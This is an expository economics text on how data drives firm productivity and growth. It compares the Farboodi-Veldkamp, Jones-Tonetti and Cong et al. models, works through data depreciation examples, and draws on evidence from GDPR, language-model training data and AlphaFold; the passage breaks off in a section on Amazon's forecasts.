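Nonrivalry alone does not make firms share too little data. Farboodi and Veldkamp find that firms in their basic model make efficient choices, even though data is nonrival, gives increasing returns and is a by-product of sales. These firms take prices as given and do not fear that selling data will help a newcomer take over their product. A seller weighs the fraction of data it loses in a sale against the price it receives.

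How far this contradicts Jones and Tonetti depends on what the lost fraction represents. The efficiency result is convincing if the fraction represents the expense of trading, because a planner would have to bear that expense too, and a firm that holds data back is right to do so. The result is not convincing if the fraction represents lost market power, because the seller's loss is then partly a gain to its competitors or their customers, and a planner would want more sharing than the firm chooses.

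When Farboodi and Veldkamp add externalities (effects on others that a firm ignores) to their model, firms trade more data than is best for society. The clearest case is data that a firm uses to win customers from its rivals. For example, a shop might spend $5,000 on data for targeted advertising and attract 100 customers from a rival, each worth $80 in profit. The shop is $3,000 better off, but its rival loses $8,000. If the customers are no better served, the two shops together are $5,000 worse off. The rival then has the same reason to buy data to win the customers back, so firms produce and trade too much of this kind of data.

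The two models are closer than their conclusions suggest. If firms in Jones and Tonetti's model did not fear displacement, they would sell all their data, and the planner would want them to sell less to protect privacy. Firms hoard data because sharing it can hurt them, and they sell too much of it when the harm falls on others. The same firm may well do both, withholding driving data that would make all cars safer while selling browsing records that mainly help advertisers compete for the same buyers. A rule that encouraged or banned all data sales would then be wrong for one of the two kinds of data.

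### What Europe's privacy law did to firms' data

No country has tried the four arrangements side by side, but the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs how organisations collect and process personal information, gives some evidence on what happens when data becomes harder to use. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez-Hernández and colleagues, 2024) uses seven years of records from a global cloud-computing provider. It compares the change in EU firms' cloud use after the law took effect in May 2018 with the change at comparable American firms over the same period. This method, known as difference-in-differences, removes trends common to both groups, such as falling storage prices. It assumes that without the law, cloud use in the two groups would have followed parallel trends.

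EU firms cut the data they stored by 26 percent and their data processing by 15 percent relative to the American firms, so they held roughly 13 percent less data for each unit of computing. A chart in *Firm Responses to the EU's Data Privacy Requirements*, a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of the study's first version, shows an almost linear decline that reached about 35 percent seven quarters after the law.

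To convert these changes into costs, Demirer and colleagues estimated a production function that combines data with computation. The two are strong complements, so a firm with less data also has less use for computing power and cannot easily substitute one for the other. Firms behaved as if the law had made data 22 percent more expensive, but their total production costs rose by only 0.1 to 0.6 percent because data contributes little to production compared with computation.

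These figures offer a rough check on the size of η. If data accounted for just under 5 percent of costs, as Jones and Tonetti's baseline implies for GDP, a 22 percent increase in its price would raise total costs by about 1 percent. The estimated increase in costs is smaller and corresponds to a data share of about 0.5 to 2.7 percent. That supports the lower end of the values that Jones and Tonetti tried, but the two shares measure different things. Theirs includes the value of the information in the data, whereas a study of cloud use measures how much data firms store and process, and a small file of customers' locations may be worth more than a large archive of old video.

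The study provides much less evidence about sharing, because it measures the data each firm keeps in the cloud, not what firms buy from or sell to one another. It therefore cannot show whether the law reduced the knowledge that passes between firms. It also does not estimate the value of the privacy that consumers gained. The rise in production costs falls on the firms themselves, and any loss to other companies that would have learned from the missing data is additional.

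The GDPR's small costs are also compatible with Jones and Tonetti's model, in which a ban halves consumption. With η = 0.06, a firm in the model that loses 26 percent of its data produces only 1.8 percent less with the same workers. The ban does far more damage because it takes away nearly all the data a firm could use, while European firms kept about three-quarters of theirs. To test the model's main claim, economists would need to observe firms that lost or gained access to the data of many others.

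## Why does data used for prediction lose value as it accumulates?

In Farboodi and Veldkamp's model, firms use data only to make forecasts. A forecast can at best be exactly right, so the better a firm's forecasts already are, the less it gains from extra data. The things it forecasts also keep changing, so its old data becomes less useful. A firm that knows a lot loses a larger share of its knowledge each year than a firm that knows little. In Jones and Tonetti's formula, by contrast, every doubling of a firm's data raises its output by the same percentage.

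### A firm that forecasts a moving target

Suppose a drinks company must decide how sweet to make its lemonade. Customers have a favourite sweetness, which changes over time and which the company doesn't know. The closer the recipe is to that sweetness, the better the product. In Farboodi and Veldkamp's model, the recipe stands for any choice that a good forecast would improve, such as how many staff to hire or which suppliers to use.

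Part of the customers' taste, θ, is something the company can learn about. It changes according to

θ_next = θ̄ + ρ × (θ − θ̄) + shock

Here θ̄ is the long-run average, and ρ, the persistence of the target, is the fraction of today's deviation from the average that carries over to the next period. The variance of the shocks, σ_θ², measures how much the target moves. The rest of the customers' taste is random, like the effect of a freak heatwave, so no amount of data can predict it. In the simplest version of the model, quality equals a maximum, Ā, minus the square of the gap between the recipe and the customers' taste, so doubling the gap quadruples the loss in quality.

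Each sale produces data, such as a review or a repeat order, which gives the company a noisy reading of next period's θ. A company that makes twice as many bottles gets twice as many readings. Veldkamp and Chung trace this idea to older business cycle models, in which economic activity reveals information about the state of the economy. That information was available to everyone, but in this model each company owns its data and can keep or sell it.

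### The stock of knowledge

Farboodi and Veldkamp summarise everything a firm knows in one number, the stock of knowledge:

Ω = 1 / (expected squared error of the firm's forecast of θ)

The precision of the company's forecast, Ω, is one divided by its expected squared error. If the forecasts typically miss by 0.1, the squared error is 0.01 and Ω is 100. Expected quality is then Ā − 1/Ω − σ_u², where σ_u² is the variance of the unpredictable part of taste.

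Data has diminishing returns because the expected squared error depends on Ω through the term 1/Ω. Raising Ω from 50 to 51 reduces the error by about 0.0004. Raising it from 200 to 201 reduces the error by about 0.000025, or one-sixteenth as much.

From one period to the next, the stock of knowledge changes according to

Ω_next = 1 / (ρ²/Ω + σ_θ²) + m/σ_ε²

The first term is the part of the firm's present knowledge that remains useful after the target has moved. The second is the contribution of m new data points, each with noise of variance σ_ε². The two terms add together because, under Bayes' law, precisions do so when the pieces of evidence are independent and normally distributed.

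### Why abundant data ages faster

A summary by Columbia Business School describes data as durable because companies can analyse it repeatedly, but in the model, data still loses value as the quantity being predicted changes.

To find the rate, suppose the company learns nothing new for one period. Its squared forecast error starts at 1/Ω. The target keeps only a fraction ρ of its deviation from the average, which shrinks the error to ρ²/Ω, and the new shock then adds σ_θ². Turning this error back into a precision gives

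knowledge left = 1 / (ρ²/Ω + σ_θ²) = Ω / (ρ² + σ_θ²Ω)

The fraction that survives is 1/(ρ² + σ_θ²Ω), so

depreciation rate = 1 − 1/(ρ² + σ_θ²Ω)

Farboodi and Veldkamp set ρ at 0.98 and σ_θ² at 0.0026. With these values, the rate depends heavily on how much the company already knows:

| Stock of knowledge, Ω | Squared error now | Squared error one period later | Knowledge left | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
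| 50 | 0.0200 | 0.0218 | 46 | 8% |
| 200 | 0.0050 | 0.0074 | 135 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0036 | 281 | 72% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.0026 | 385 | Practically all |

The shock adds 0.0026 to every company's error. This raises the error by 13 percent for the company with an Ω of 50 and by 52 percent for the company with an Ω of 200, because the second company's error was smaller to begin with. Similarly, if a friend walks 50 metres, it matters little to someone who knew the friend's position to the nearest kilometre, but a lot to someone who knew it to the nearest metre. However much a company learns about today's taste, it can never carry more than 385 units of knowledge into the next period.

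A firm deciding whether to collect more data cares about the last unit, which loses value faster than the average unit. An extra unit of knowledge today leaves 0.81 units next period if the firm's stock of knowledge, Ω, is 50, but only 0.44 if Ω is 200. The firm needs new data worth about 4 units every period to stay at 50 and 65 to stay at 200, so maintaining four times the knowledge takes about sixteen times the data.

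The rate also rises with persistence. This seems backwards, but it happens because Ω includes what the company knows about the long-run average. With the calibrated values, guessing the average gives an Ω of about 15 without any recent data. If ρ were zero, today's data would be useless for predicting tomorrow, yet guessing the average would give an Ω of 385, and the formula could show knowledge increasing. The formula therefore measures how quickly forecasts get worse rather than how quickly recent data becomes irrelevant. Excluding the 15 units that come from knowing the average, the companies with stocks of 50 and 200 lose about 12 and 35 percent of their knowledge.

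A constant depreciation rate can match the formula at only one level of knowledge, Ω. Farboodi and Veldkamp cite two rates used in accounting: 30 percent a year for software, and 6.6 percent, from a rule that spreads the cost of intangible assets over 15 years. With their parameters, the 6.6 percent rate matches the formula when Ω is about 42, and the 30 percent rate when Ω is about 180. These parameters are a rough proxy, based on fluctuations in US productivity rather than on how an actual dataset aged. The reasoning is that new technology is a major cause of changes in the best technique.

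### How fast real data ages

Experiments with language models provide more direct evidence. In *Time and the Value of Data*, Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2022) trained a small model to predict the next word in Reddit posts. They calculated that 100 megabytes of seven-year-old text would give the same accuracy as 50 megabytes of current text. They also proved, for the general problem of learning a probability distribution, that an unlimited amount of old data can be worth only a limited amount of fresh data, and that larger datasets lose a larger percentage of their value. Both results match Farboodi and Veldkamp's formula, although the two teams started from different models.

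In a companion study, Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2021), in *Time Dependency, Data Flow, and Competitive Advantage*, compared Reddit topics using 100 megabytes of text at a time. Their half-lives, the time a dataset takes to lose half its value, vary enormously:

| Topic | Half-life | Loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| History | Over 100 years | 0.4% |
| Relationships | 67 years | 1% |
| Technology | 13 years | 5% |
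| All of Reddit | 8 years | 8% |
| Politics | 4.6 years | 14% |
| World news | 3 years | 21% |
| Hockey | 2.8 years | 22% |

The differences make sense if data loses value faster when what it predicts changes more. Posts about basketball's NBA lose value nearly twice as fast as posts about American football's NFL, which Valavi and colleagues attribute to basketball's longer season of 82 games per team, compared with 16. The model fits the timing less well, because its shocks have the same variance every period, while political posts from October 2012 lost most of their value in 2015 and early 2016, ahead of a US presidential election. A firm that assumed a constant depreciation rate would have written off those posts too quickly at first and too slowly later.

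The web text that AI developers use shows the same drift. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, trained a separate language model on each year's text and tested it on every other year's. The further apart the two years were, the worse the model did compared with one trained on the test year's own text. The penalty was larger when the test text was newer than the training text, as it is for any firm that uses past data to serve future customers. Some of this effect comes from a change in the archive rather than in the world, because Common Crawl, the main public archive of web pages, widened its coverage in 2017.

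Old data can make predictions worse. Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, updated language models month by month with web pages from 2013 to 2024. Mixing in older pages helped on stable subjects, such as mathematics and the long-established programming library NumPy, but hurt on fast-changing ones, such as the newer library PyTorch and the programming forum Stack Overflow. This cannot happen in Farboodi and Veldkamp's model, where firms know exactly how quickly the target changes and give each old record the right weight. Real training methods don't automatically weight old data correctly, so to that extent the model overstates the value of keeping it.

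### The feedback loop and the slow start of new firms

While a firm has little data, the data feedback loop can outweigh diminishing returns. Better forecasts raise product quality, which makes it worth producing more. In Jones and Tonetti's model the loop is equally strong at every size, but here it is strongest when data is scarce, because that is when each new record improves forecasts most.

A numerical example shows how the two forces interact. Suppose the expected quality of the lemonade is 1 − 20/Ω, and perfect quality would lead the company to produce enough to gain 30 units of knowledge a period. If capital earns 40 percent of income, as in Farboodi and Veldkamp's calibration, and the company simply maximises current profit, its new data is worth 30 × quality^(2/3). With the same ρ and σ_θ² as before, its knowledge changes as follows:

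| Stock of knowledge, Ω | New data | Lost to ageing | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 3.9 | 0.3 | +3.6 |
| 30 | 14.4 | 1.1 | +13.3 |
| 50 | 21.3 | 4.1 | +17.2 |
| 100 | 25.9 | 18.1 | +7.8 |
| 140 | 27.1 | 34.3 | −7.2 |

The company's knowledge grows slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again, so its graph over time looks like a stretched S. It levels off at an Ω of about 122, where new data adds just enough to replace the knowledge lost as old data ages.

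In the same example, a company without data has an Ω of about 15, at which expected quality is below zero and every sale loses money. If it refuses to sell at a loss, it produces nothing and so collects no data. To become profitable, it has to sell bad lemonade at a loss until it has learned enough, or buy data from someone else. Farboodi and Veldkamp prove that any firm whose goods would have negative quality without data must make a loss before it can earn a profit.

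Such losses are an investment in data, but accounts don't record them that way because accounting rules let a firm count data as an asset only if it bought the data. In Farboodi and Veldkamp's simulation of a young firm, data missing from the books makes up about 15 percent of the firm's market value at first and about 30 percent later. They compare such a firm with Amazon, which lost $2.8 billion in its early days before becoming very profitable. The comparison is suggestive at best, because Amazon was also paying for warehouses and low prices, so its losses don't show how much it spent on learning.

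S-shaped growth is possible but not inevitable. Farboodi and Veldkamp's proof requires, among other things, that returns to capital diminish quickly, that prices are high enough and that firms can expand their use of data cheaply. With other parameters, growth slows from the start. Growth also depends on a firm's competitors. When all firms in the simulated economy begin with little data, good products are scarce and fetch high prices. These prices encourage production and speed up learning, so the economy grows fast at first and then gradually slows. A lone newcomer doesn't get such high prices, because established firms' good products have already driven them down.

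The trap would help explain why an industry might have many small firms, a few giants and few medium-sized ones. Farboodi and Veldkamp suggest that a government could help small firms escape it by collecting data itself and sharing it with them. They cite research on China, where the state shared data with some AI companies, which seems to have helped them grow.

### What a firm gives up when it sells data

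A firm can escape the trap faster by buying data. In the model, a buyer adds all the data it purchases to its stock, while the seller loses only a fraction, ι, of what it sells. If ι is 0.2, the lemonade company receives the price of five records for each one it gives up. If ι is 1, the seller loses all the data it sells, as it would with oil. Farboodi and Veldkamp set ι to 1 when they fit the model to the US economy, so that firms do not trade data in the long run. The fitted model therefore leaves out any gain from reuse.

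The loss depends only on the number of sales. The company loses two records whether it sells ten different records or sells one record ten times, even though in the second case it started with only one. A limit on sales keeps the total from falling below zero.

This makes the model easy to solve, but it oddly implies that the seller's forecasts and lemonade get worse because its stock of knowledge shrinks. That fits a privacy rule that forces a company to stop using the records it passes on, but not a loss of market power, which doesn't affect the lemonade's quality.

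Liu and colleagues argue that data loses value partly because a seller cannot credibly promise to withhold the same data from later customers, which weakens its monopoly power. Subscriptions restore that power, presumably because a customer who pays month by month can leave once too many others have the data. Liu and colleagues conclude that subscriptions are nevertheless better for consumers, because they give sellers a reason to invest in high-quality data.

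### Why prediction data alone cannot sustain growth

Growth is sustained, in Farboodi and Veldkamp's definition, if from some date onwards the growth rate always stays above some positive minimum. They prove that the accumulation of data could achieve this only if two conditions both held:

1. As forecast errors approach zero, output would have to approach infinity.
2. Nothing that matters for production could be truly random.

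The first condition fails for the lemonade company because even the perfect recipe makes lemonade of finite quality. Farboodi and Veldkamp argue more generally that a society that knew tomorrow's conditions today could produce today what it would otherwise have produced tomorrow, which is a finite amount.

Even if the first condition held, the second would still be a barrier. Suppose quality equalled one divided by the expected squared error, so that perfect foresight would make it infinite. If chance alone contributes 0.01 to that error, quality can never exceed 100, however much data the company collects.

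If output has a ceiling, it cannot grow at a steady rate forever. In Farboodi and Veldkamp's calibration, unlimited data would have raised US GDP in 2018 by only 12 percent. An economy growing at 1 percent a year would reach that limit in about eleven years.

Growth would slow towards zero even if data did not age. If the target never moved, data would not depreciate and the stock of knowledge could grow forever. The company's lemonade would get ever closer to perfect, but each improvement would be smaller than the last. Ageing stops the company short of perfection, because at some point all its new data goes into replacing what it has lost.

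### Why reuse does not remove the limit

Nonrivalry makes data more abundant, but more data does not help much once forecasts are good. Suppose ten lemonade companies like the one above sell to customers with the same tastes, and each can use all the others' data at no cost. Each then gets ten times as much new data for any given amount of production. Its knowledge settles at about 516 instead of 122, and the quality of its lemonade rises by 15 percent. With a hundred companies instead of ten, quality rises by another 3.4 percent. Even an unlimited number of companies could add only another 0.6 percent.

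In Jones and Tonetti's formula, with η at 0.06, a tenfold increase in data also raises output by about 15 percent, but so does every further tenfold increase. The two models can therefore imply the same benefit from sharing data among ten firms but completely different long-run outcomes.

Sharing would also make each company's knowledge depreciate faster. At an Ω of 122, the company loses 22 percent of its knowledge each period, and at 516 it loses 57 percent. The shared pool would be valuable mainly as a supply of fresh data, and last year's records would be worth much less than this month's.

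### Which uses of data have a best possible answer?

The proof is sound for the kind of forecast it describes, and it matters in practice because many uses of data are of that kind. A shop that knows exactly how many umbrellas it will sell tomorrow cannot do better than to order that number. The same holds for setting staff levels, planning delivery routes and detecting fraud. Veldkamp and Chung discuss matching, such as pairing workers with jobs, as another way to model data. This also has a limit, because no match can be better than the best one available.

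Data used to design products is harder to classify. In *A Growth Model of the Data Economy*, conference slides on an early version of the model, Loualiche (2020) asked why maximum quality should be fixed at all, and how data differs from research if firms use it to create new products, such as Netflix shows. Loualiche observed that if the maximum represents short-run productivity, the data in the model is mostly for estimating demand. If it represents a theoretical limit like the speed of light, it restricts growth much less but is hard to connect with actual data.

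The 2026 version of the model partly addresses this with an extension in which firms use data to decide which features to give a product as well as how to make each one. However, the list of possible features is fixed, and each has a maximum quality. The extension therefore describes a drinks company working out how much sugar and lemon its customers want, but not the invention of the refrigerator, which changed what the company could sell.

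In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) consider data that trains AI economically distinct from other data used for prediction, because firms can copy the trained model on a large scale and because, they argue, the data does not depreciate. They acknowledge that all data serves prediction at a high level, since even a large language model learns to predict the next piece of text.

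A driving program, like a demand forecast, has a best possible performance, but its value does not rise smoothly as its errors fall. An improvement that makes the program safe enough to drive without a person saves a driver's wages in every vehicle that runs a copy. Once the program drives almost perfectly, more driving data adds little, so any further growth has to come from elsewhere, such as more cars or more kinds of work for machines to do.

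Some training data loses value as it ages, so the claim that training data does not depreciate is too strong as a general rule. The claim is reasonable for recordings of how to fold a shirt or solve an equation, since neither task changes much. But a program that learned tax law from ten-year-old returns would make expensive mistakes, and Thomas and colleagues' results contradict the claim for general web text.

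A deeper objection to Farboodi and Veldkamp's argument about foresight is that their basic model assumes technology does not change. With today's technology, knowing tomorrow's conditions yields only a finite amount of output. Suppose a drug company had data that let it predict perfectly which of a thousand molecules would cure a disease. The company could not gain anything from a more accurate forecast, but the cure would remain available, and the next discovery could build on it. When Farboodi and Veldkamp let improvements in quality accumulate in this way, data can sustain growth.

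## Can data used in research sustain growth?

Data can sustain growth through research because discoveries outlast the data used to make them. Whether that growth continues forever depends on how much existing discoveries help produce new ones and how much data people are willing to supply.

### Forecasts that make lasting improvements

In Farboodi and Veldkamp's basic model, a product's quality depends on the current forecast alone. In their extension, quality never falls, and the forecast determines how much it rises:

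quality = last period's quality + step

A more accurate forecast produces a larger step, and a forecast that is too poor produces none. In the lemonade example, a company with a stock of knowledge of 122 makes lemonade of quality 0.84 in the basic model. In the extension, the quality of its lemonade rises by 0.84 every period. The company can keep improving at this rate without making its forecasts more accurate, as long as it gets enough new data to replace what it loses to ageing.

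Steps of a fixed size remove the ceiling on quality, but they do not sustain growth as Farboodi and Veldkamp define it. A step of 0.84 improves quality by 8.4 percent when quality is 10 but by only 0.84 percent when it is 100, so the growth rate falls towards zero. Farboodi and Veldkamp note that steps proportional to existing quality could sustain exponential growth. For steps to be proportional, an equally accurate forecast must improve a product by the same percentage however good the product already is.

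Farboodi and Veldkamp add that the extension makes sense only if information from transactions can lead to technologies that sustain growth. Loyalty-card records are unlikely to reveal how to build a better battery, though performance records from a million electric cars might. They conclude that statisticians should measure data used for research separately from other data.

### New products from data and researchers

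Cong and colleagues put data directly into research. Firms buy data from consumers, hire researchers and invent new intermediate goods, such as components, which other firms use to make final products. The number of inventions each year is

new goods = B × N^ζ × D^ξ × H^(1 − ξ)

N is the number of existing goods, D is all the data consumers supply that year, H is the number of researchers, and B is a constant. The exponent ξ is the weight of data relative to researchers, and ζ measures how much past inventions help with new ones. The data becomes worthless after one period, but the goods remain, and later researchers build on them. Cong and colleagues call this "dynamic nonrivalry".

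Income per person rises in proportion to N. Because ζ is below 1, the model is semi-endogenous, and research inputs have to keep growing. Income can grow at a steady rate g only if

(1 − ζ) × g = ξ × (growth of data) + (1 − ξ) × (growth of researchers)

In the long run, the number of researchers grows at the same rate as the population. The supply of data depends on consumers, who dislike losing privacy. Cong and colleagues illustrate the model with these values:

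| Parameter | Meaning | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | Population growth | 2% a year | Standard |
| ζ | Help from past inventions | 0.85 | Chosen by the modellers |
| ξ | Weight of data in research | 0.5 | Chosen by the modellers |
| a | How fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer | 2.5 | Standard |
| p | How fast the harm to privacy rises with the data supplied | 1.5 | Chosen by the modellers |

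Their formula for long-run growth gives

g = p × n / [(1 − ζ) × p + ξ × (a − 1)] = 0.03 / 0.975 = 3.08% a year

Data supplied per person changes at the rate −g × (a − 1)/p, which is −3.08 percent a year. Income grows at a rate of the same size only because a − 1 happens to equal p. About every 23 years, income doubles and the data each person supplies halves.

People supply less data as they get richer because they value each dollar less. When income doubles, the payment for each person's data also doubles, but each dollar is worth only 18 percent as much to them, so the whole payment is worth about 35 percent of what it was. People cut back until the harm to their privacy has also fallen to about 35 percent of its earlier level, which happens when they supply half as much data.

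In this example, the total amount of data falls by 1.08 percent a year even though the population is growing. Long-run income growth comes entirely from the rising number of researchers, so income would stop growing if the population did. The shrinking supply of data slows this growth. If total data stayed constant, income would grow by 6.67 percent a year.

When a is above 1, Cong and colleagues' formula implies that growth falls as the weight on data, ξ, increases, although they write that growth rises with ξ. Raising ξ from 0.5 to 0.75 lowers growth from 3.08 to 2.22 percent, because it shifts weight from researchers, whose number is rising, to data, whose supply is falling. The result also depends on who owns the data. Firms that own it do not bear the loss of privacy, so the amount they use per person can rise in the long run, although more slowly than income.

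Data matters more to economies just starting to grow. In the model, the supply of data cannot grow faster than consumption, so an economy with little growth generates little new data for research. In a simulation, this limit delays an economy that starts with almost no growth by nearly 200 years. Better digital infrastructure or looser privacy rules shorten the delay, but even removing the limit closes only part of the gap with an economy that started ahead. The simulation shows what is possible in the model and does not describe any particular country.

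### Growth with a constant population

In *Endogenous Growth Under Multiple Uses of Data*, Cong, Wei and colleagues (2021) hold the population constant and let the same data serve both production and research. For example, a carmaker could use driving records to improve the braking of its current cars while a start-up uses the same records to invent a new sensor. An intermediary sells the records to both firms, so drivers receive two payments for one loss of privacy.

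Existing firms multiply their labour by D^η, as in Jones and Tonetti's model, with η at 0.1. The research equation is

new goods = B × N × D^ξ × H^(1 − ξ)

It differs from the earlier equation only in that the exponent on N is now 1, so new ideas rise in full proportion to existing ones. Dividing both sides by N gives

growth rate of N = B × D^ξ × H^(1 − ξ)

When research uses data, a constant amount of data and a constant number of researchers produce constant growth forever. More data in research permanently raises the growth rate, whereas more data used only in production raises the level of output but not its long-run growth rate. Using data in both raises growth further, because the extra payment persuades people to supply more data. In the numerical example, adding the production use raises the best attainable growth rate by only about 0.2 percent of its value.

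Semi-endogenous theorists dispute the exponent of 1, which Romer also used. A slightly lower exponent would make little difference for a long time. If the exponent, ζ, were 0.85 and research inputs stayed constant, growth that started at 2 percent a year would still be 1.54 percent after a century and 0.5 percent after a thousand years.

However, the evidence points to a much lower value of the exponent ζ. If income grows by 2 percent a year, the 5 percent annual fall in research productivity that Jones cites implies that 1 − ζ is about 2.5, compared with 0.15 in the growing-population model and zero in the constant-population one. With 1 − ζ at 2.5, growth would halve in 20 years if research inputs stayed constant. In the growing-population example, the same value would cut long-run growth from 3.08 to 0.67 percent a year.

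Cong and colleagues defend their assumption by arguing that semi-endogenous models wrongly predict that income stops growing when the population does. This is weak evidence for an exponent of 1, because a country with a stable population can still grow by using discoveries made elsewhere and, for decades, by moving more of its workers into research.

Lasting growth also requires that reuse does no further harm to privacy. That assumption is reasonable for discoveries, since a drug's formula does not reveal whose medical records helped to find it, but less so for the raw data, which more firms hold as the number of products rises. When Cong and colleagues modeled a harm that increases with the number of firms using the data, people supplied less and less data, and growth declined towards zero.

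### Why one model has too much data and the other too little

In both models the market employs too few researchers. As a result, firms use more data than a planner would choose in the growing-population model and less in the constant-population model.

The shortage of researchers in the growing-population model starts with market power. Inventors charge more for their intermediate goods than the goods cost to produce, so makers of final products buy fewer of them and hire more workers instead. Inventors must compete with these firms for workers at the same wage. Cong and colleagues' formulas imply that, with the values above and their other parameters, about 6 percent of workers do research in the market economy, compared with 20 percent under a planner. To invent as many goods from the same existing stock, firms would need about 3.6 times as much data as the planner. Cong and colleagues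 put the actual excess at four to five times.

They explain the excess by saying that long-run growth is the same under the market and the planner, so firms use more data to make up for the missing researchers. This explanation is incomplete because new ideas are easier to find when fewer exist, so the market could also reach the same growth rate with fewer goods. Consumers are also poorer under the market than under the planner, so they value payments for data more and are more willing to give up their privacy.

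Subsidies for researchers' wages or inventors' profits solve the problem by bringing workers into research, which a tax on data does not do. The excess also remains when firms can sell old data to newcomers. Unless the threat of displacement is extreme, these firms sell more old data than the planner would, whereas firms in Jones and Tonetti's model hoard data.

In the constant-population model, a shortage of researchers can permanently lower the growth rate. Data is less productive in research when there are fewer researchers, so inventors pay less for it and consumers supply less. Market power lowers the price of data further, as it does in Jones and Tonetti's model.

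Consumers also receive nothing for the future benefits of their data. An invention helps everyone who builds on it later, but the inventor cannot charge for that help and so cannot share its value with the people who supplied the data. Newer products also take sales from older ones, which makes each patent worth less.

In Cong and colleagues' numerical example, the market uses about a tenth of the data that the planner would. The example is far from realistic, since the planner employs 94 percent of workers in research and the number of products grows by 292 percent a year. Suppose instead that B, the efficiency of research, is low enough that income in the market economy grows by a more plausible 2 percent a year. The planner would then use four times as much data as the market and raise growth to about 12 percent a year, with two-thirds of workers in research. The market still uses too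 little data under this calibration, but the potential gain in growth is too large to believe.

The two models give opposite answers about data but similar advice. Both support subsidies for research, and neither supports a tax on data.

### Searching combinations of existing knowledge

None of these equations explains how data leads to a discovery. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, treat research as a search in which AI predicts which hypotheses are most likely to succeed, so scientists can test those first. Suppose a laboratory gets a new set of 1,000 molecules each year, 10 of which would work as a drug, and can test 50 of them. Testing at random would find one working molecule every two years on average. If the AI's predictions place half of the working molecules among the top 50, the laboratory finds five a year.

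Better predictions could at most double that to ten, however much data they used. The limit on prediction data therefore applies within each search. Discoveries can relax that limit by providing new things to combine. A hundred compounds make 4,950 pairs, and one more compound adds another 100. This could sustain growth if enough of the new combinations were useful and laboratories could test them.

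Testing may be the harder condition to meet. Agrawal and colleagues warn that the gains from AI may not appear without large investments in testing capacity. In *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, Oettl (2026) divides research into choosing questions, generating ideas, designing solutions and testing them. AI currently helps most with design, especially where there is a clear objective, enough data and too many possibilities to search exhaustively. Drug discovery meets these conditions, with about 10^60 possible drug-like molecules, but clinical trials still take more than ten years and cost about $2 billion per drug.

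Oettl multiplies the productivity of the four stages to get the productivity of research overall, and describes a bottleneck at any stage as a constraint on the whole. Multiplication understates this constraint, because it implies that designing drugs ten times as productively would make research ten times as productive even if testing did not improve. A company that can afford only two trials a year would still run two, and would gain only if its drug candidates were better than before.

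The gains also differ between sciences. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) contrasts data-rich biology with physics, where anomalies are sparse. A single value of ξ for the whole economy hides such differences.

### What open scientific data has achieved

The best recent evidence comes from research on proteins. A protein's three-dimensional shape helps explain how it works and how drugs might bind to it. Finding one shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. Researchers have published about 130,000 shapes since the 1970s, and replacing them at $100,000 each would cost about $13 billion. Google DeepMind used this public archive to train AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. The database of its predictions has grown to about 200 million structures, according to the Innovation Growth Lab (2025).

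Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, studied what happened after researchers gained access to AlphaFold's first predictions of protein shapes in July 2021. They used a curated set of 570,000 proteins, only 8 percent of which already had a shape determined by experiment. The predictions added little for that 8 percent, so those proteins served as the comparison group. Basic research on the other proteins rose by 15 to 40 percent relative to this group, and new papers on them were much more likely to cite AlphaFold.

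The predictions did not replace laboratory work. Researchers continued to publish experimental structures at almost the same rate, and many started from a predicted shape when working out the real one. This fits the assumption in both of Cong and colleagues' models that data makes researchers more productive. Laboratory work may also have continued out of habit. Hill and Stein point out that tenured scientists may prefer to continue the work they trained for.

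Hill and Stein found no increase in early drug research on the newly predicted proteins after three years. Their estimates for drugs are imprecise, and their records leave out experiments that companies keep secret. Still, this is the result one would expect if other stages of research were delaying new drugs.

The rise of 15 to 40 percent is relative to a comparison group, so it does not show that total research increased. If papers on the comparison group fell from 100 to 90 while papers on the other proteins rose from 100 to 110, the relative increase would be 22 percent with no increase in the total. The finding is stronger evidence that the data changed what scientists study. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) also concludes from the 2021 release that AI can redirect a field's attention.

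AI does not necessarily broaden research elsewhere. Oettl cites Hao and colleagues, who analyzed 41 million natural-science papers and found that scientists who adopted AI published three times as many papers, but the range of topics studied shrank by 4.6 percent. AlphaFold may be unusual because its database covers obscure proteins as well as famous ones.

Access to data can also help researchers who never use it. *How Does Data Access Shape Science?* (Nagaraj and Tranchero, 2023) studied the gradual opening of secure centres across the United States where economists can use confidential government records. The centres helped applied researchers publish more policy-relevant articles in leading journals. Some of the effect came from economists who took up related topics and methods after seeing what others had found. Cong and colleagues represent this kind of spillover with N. However, leading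 journals have limited space, so some of the extra articles probably displaced other work.

None of these studies estimates ξ or ζ, so they cannot show how much data adds to long-run growth. The data they cover also differs from the consumer records in Cong and colleagues' models. Nobody loses privacy when scientists share the shape of a protein, so the supply of such data need not fall as people get richer.

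If a society collected scientific data in proportion to its total output, income would grow by 1 percent a year with 1 − ζ at 2.5, equal weights on data and researchers, and population growth of 2 percent. The comparable rate when privacy limits the supply of data is 0.67 percent. Income would still stop growing if the population did. With 1 − ζ at 0.15, the feedback from output to data to new products would make growth accelerate without limit, which is another reason to doubt such a low value.

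## Does data collected for one product improve another?

The archive of protein shapes was useful far beyond the experiments that produced it because a program could learn from it to predict the shapes of other proteins. Growth models that pool all firms' data assume that data is similarly useful across the economy, but a supermarket might learn nothing from a carmaker's records even if it had access to them.

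To test whether data from one product improves another, researchers have to hold the second product's own data constant, add data from the first and see whether the second improves. Much of the evidence on the value of data doesn't do this. If a firm improves as it gathers records on its own customers, that shows only that its own data is useful. The GDPR studies measured how much data firms held, but not whose products it came from.

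### Why more products did not improve Amazon's forecasts

Amazon has to predict how much of each product it will sell. Its data can grow because a product has been on sale for longer or because Amazon sells more products. Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*, used Amazon's sales records to measure the two effects separately. In theory, relative forecast errors should shrink in proportion to

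1/√N + 1/√T

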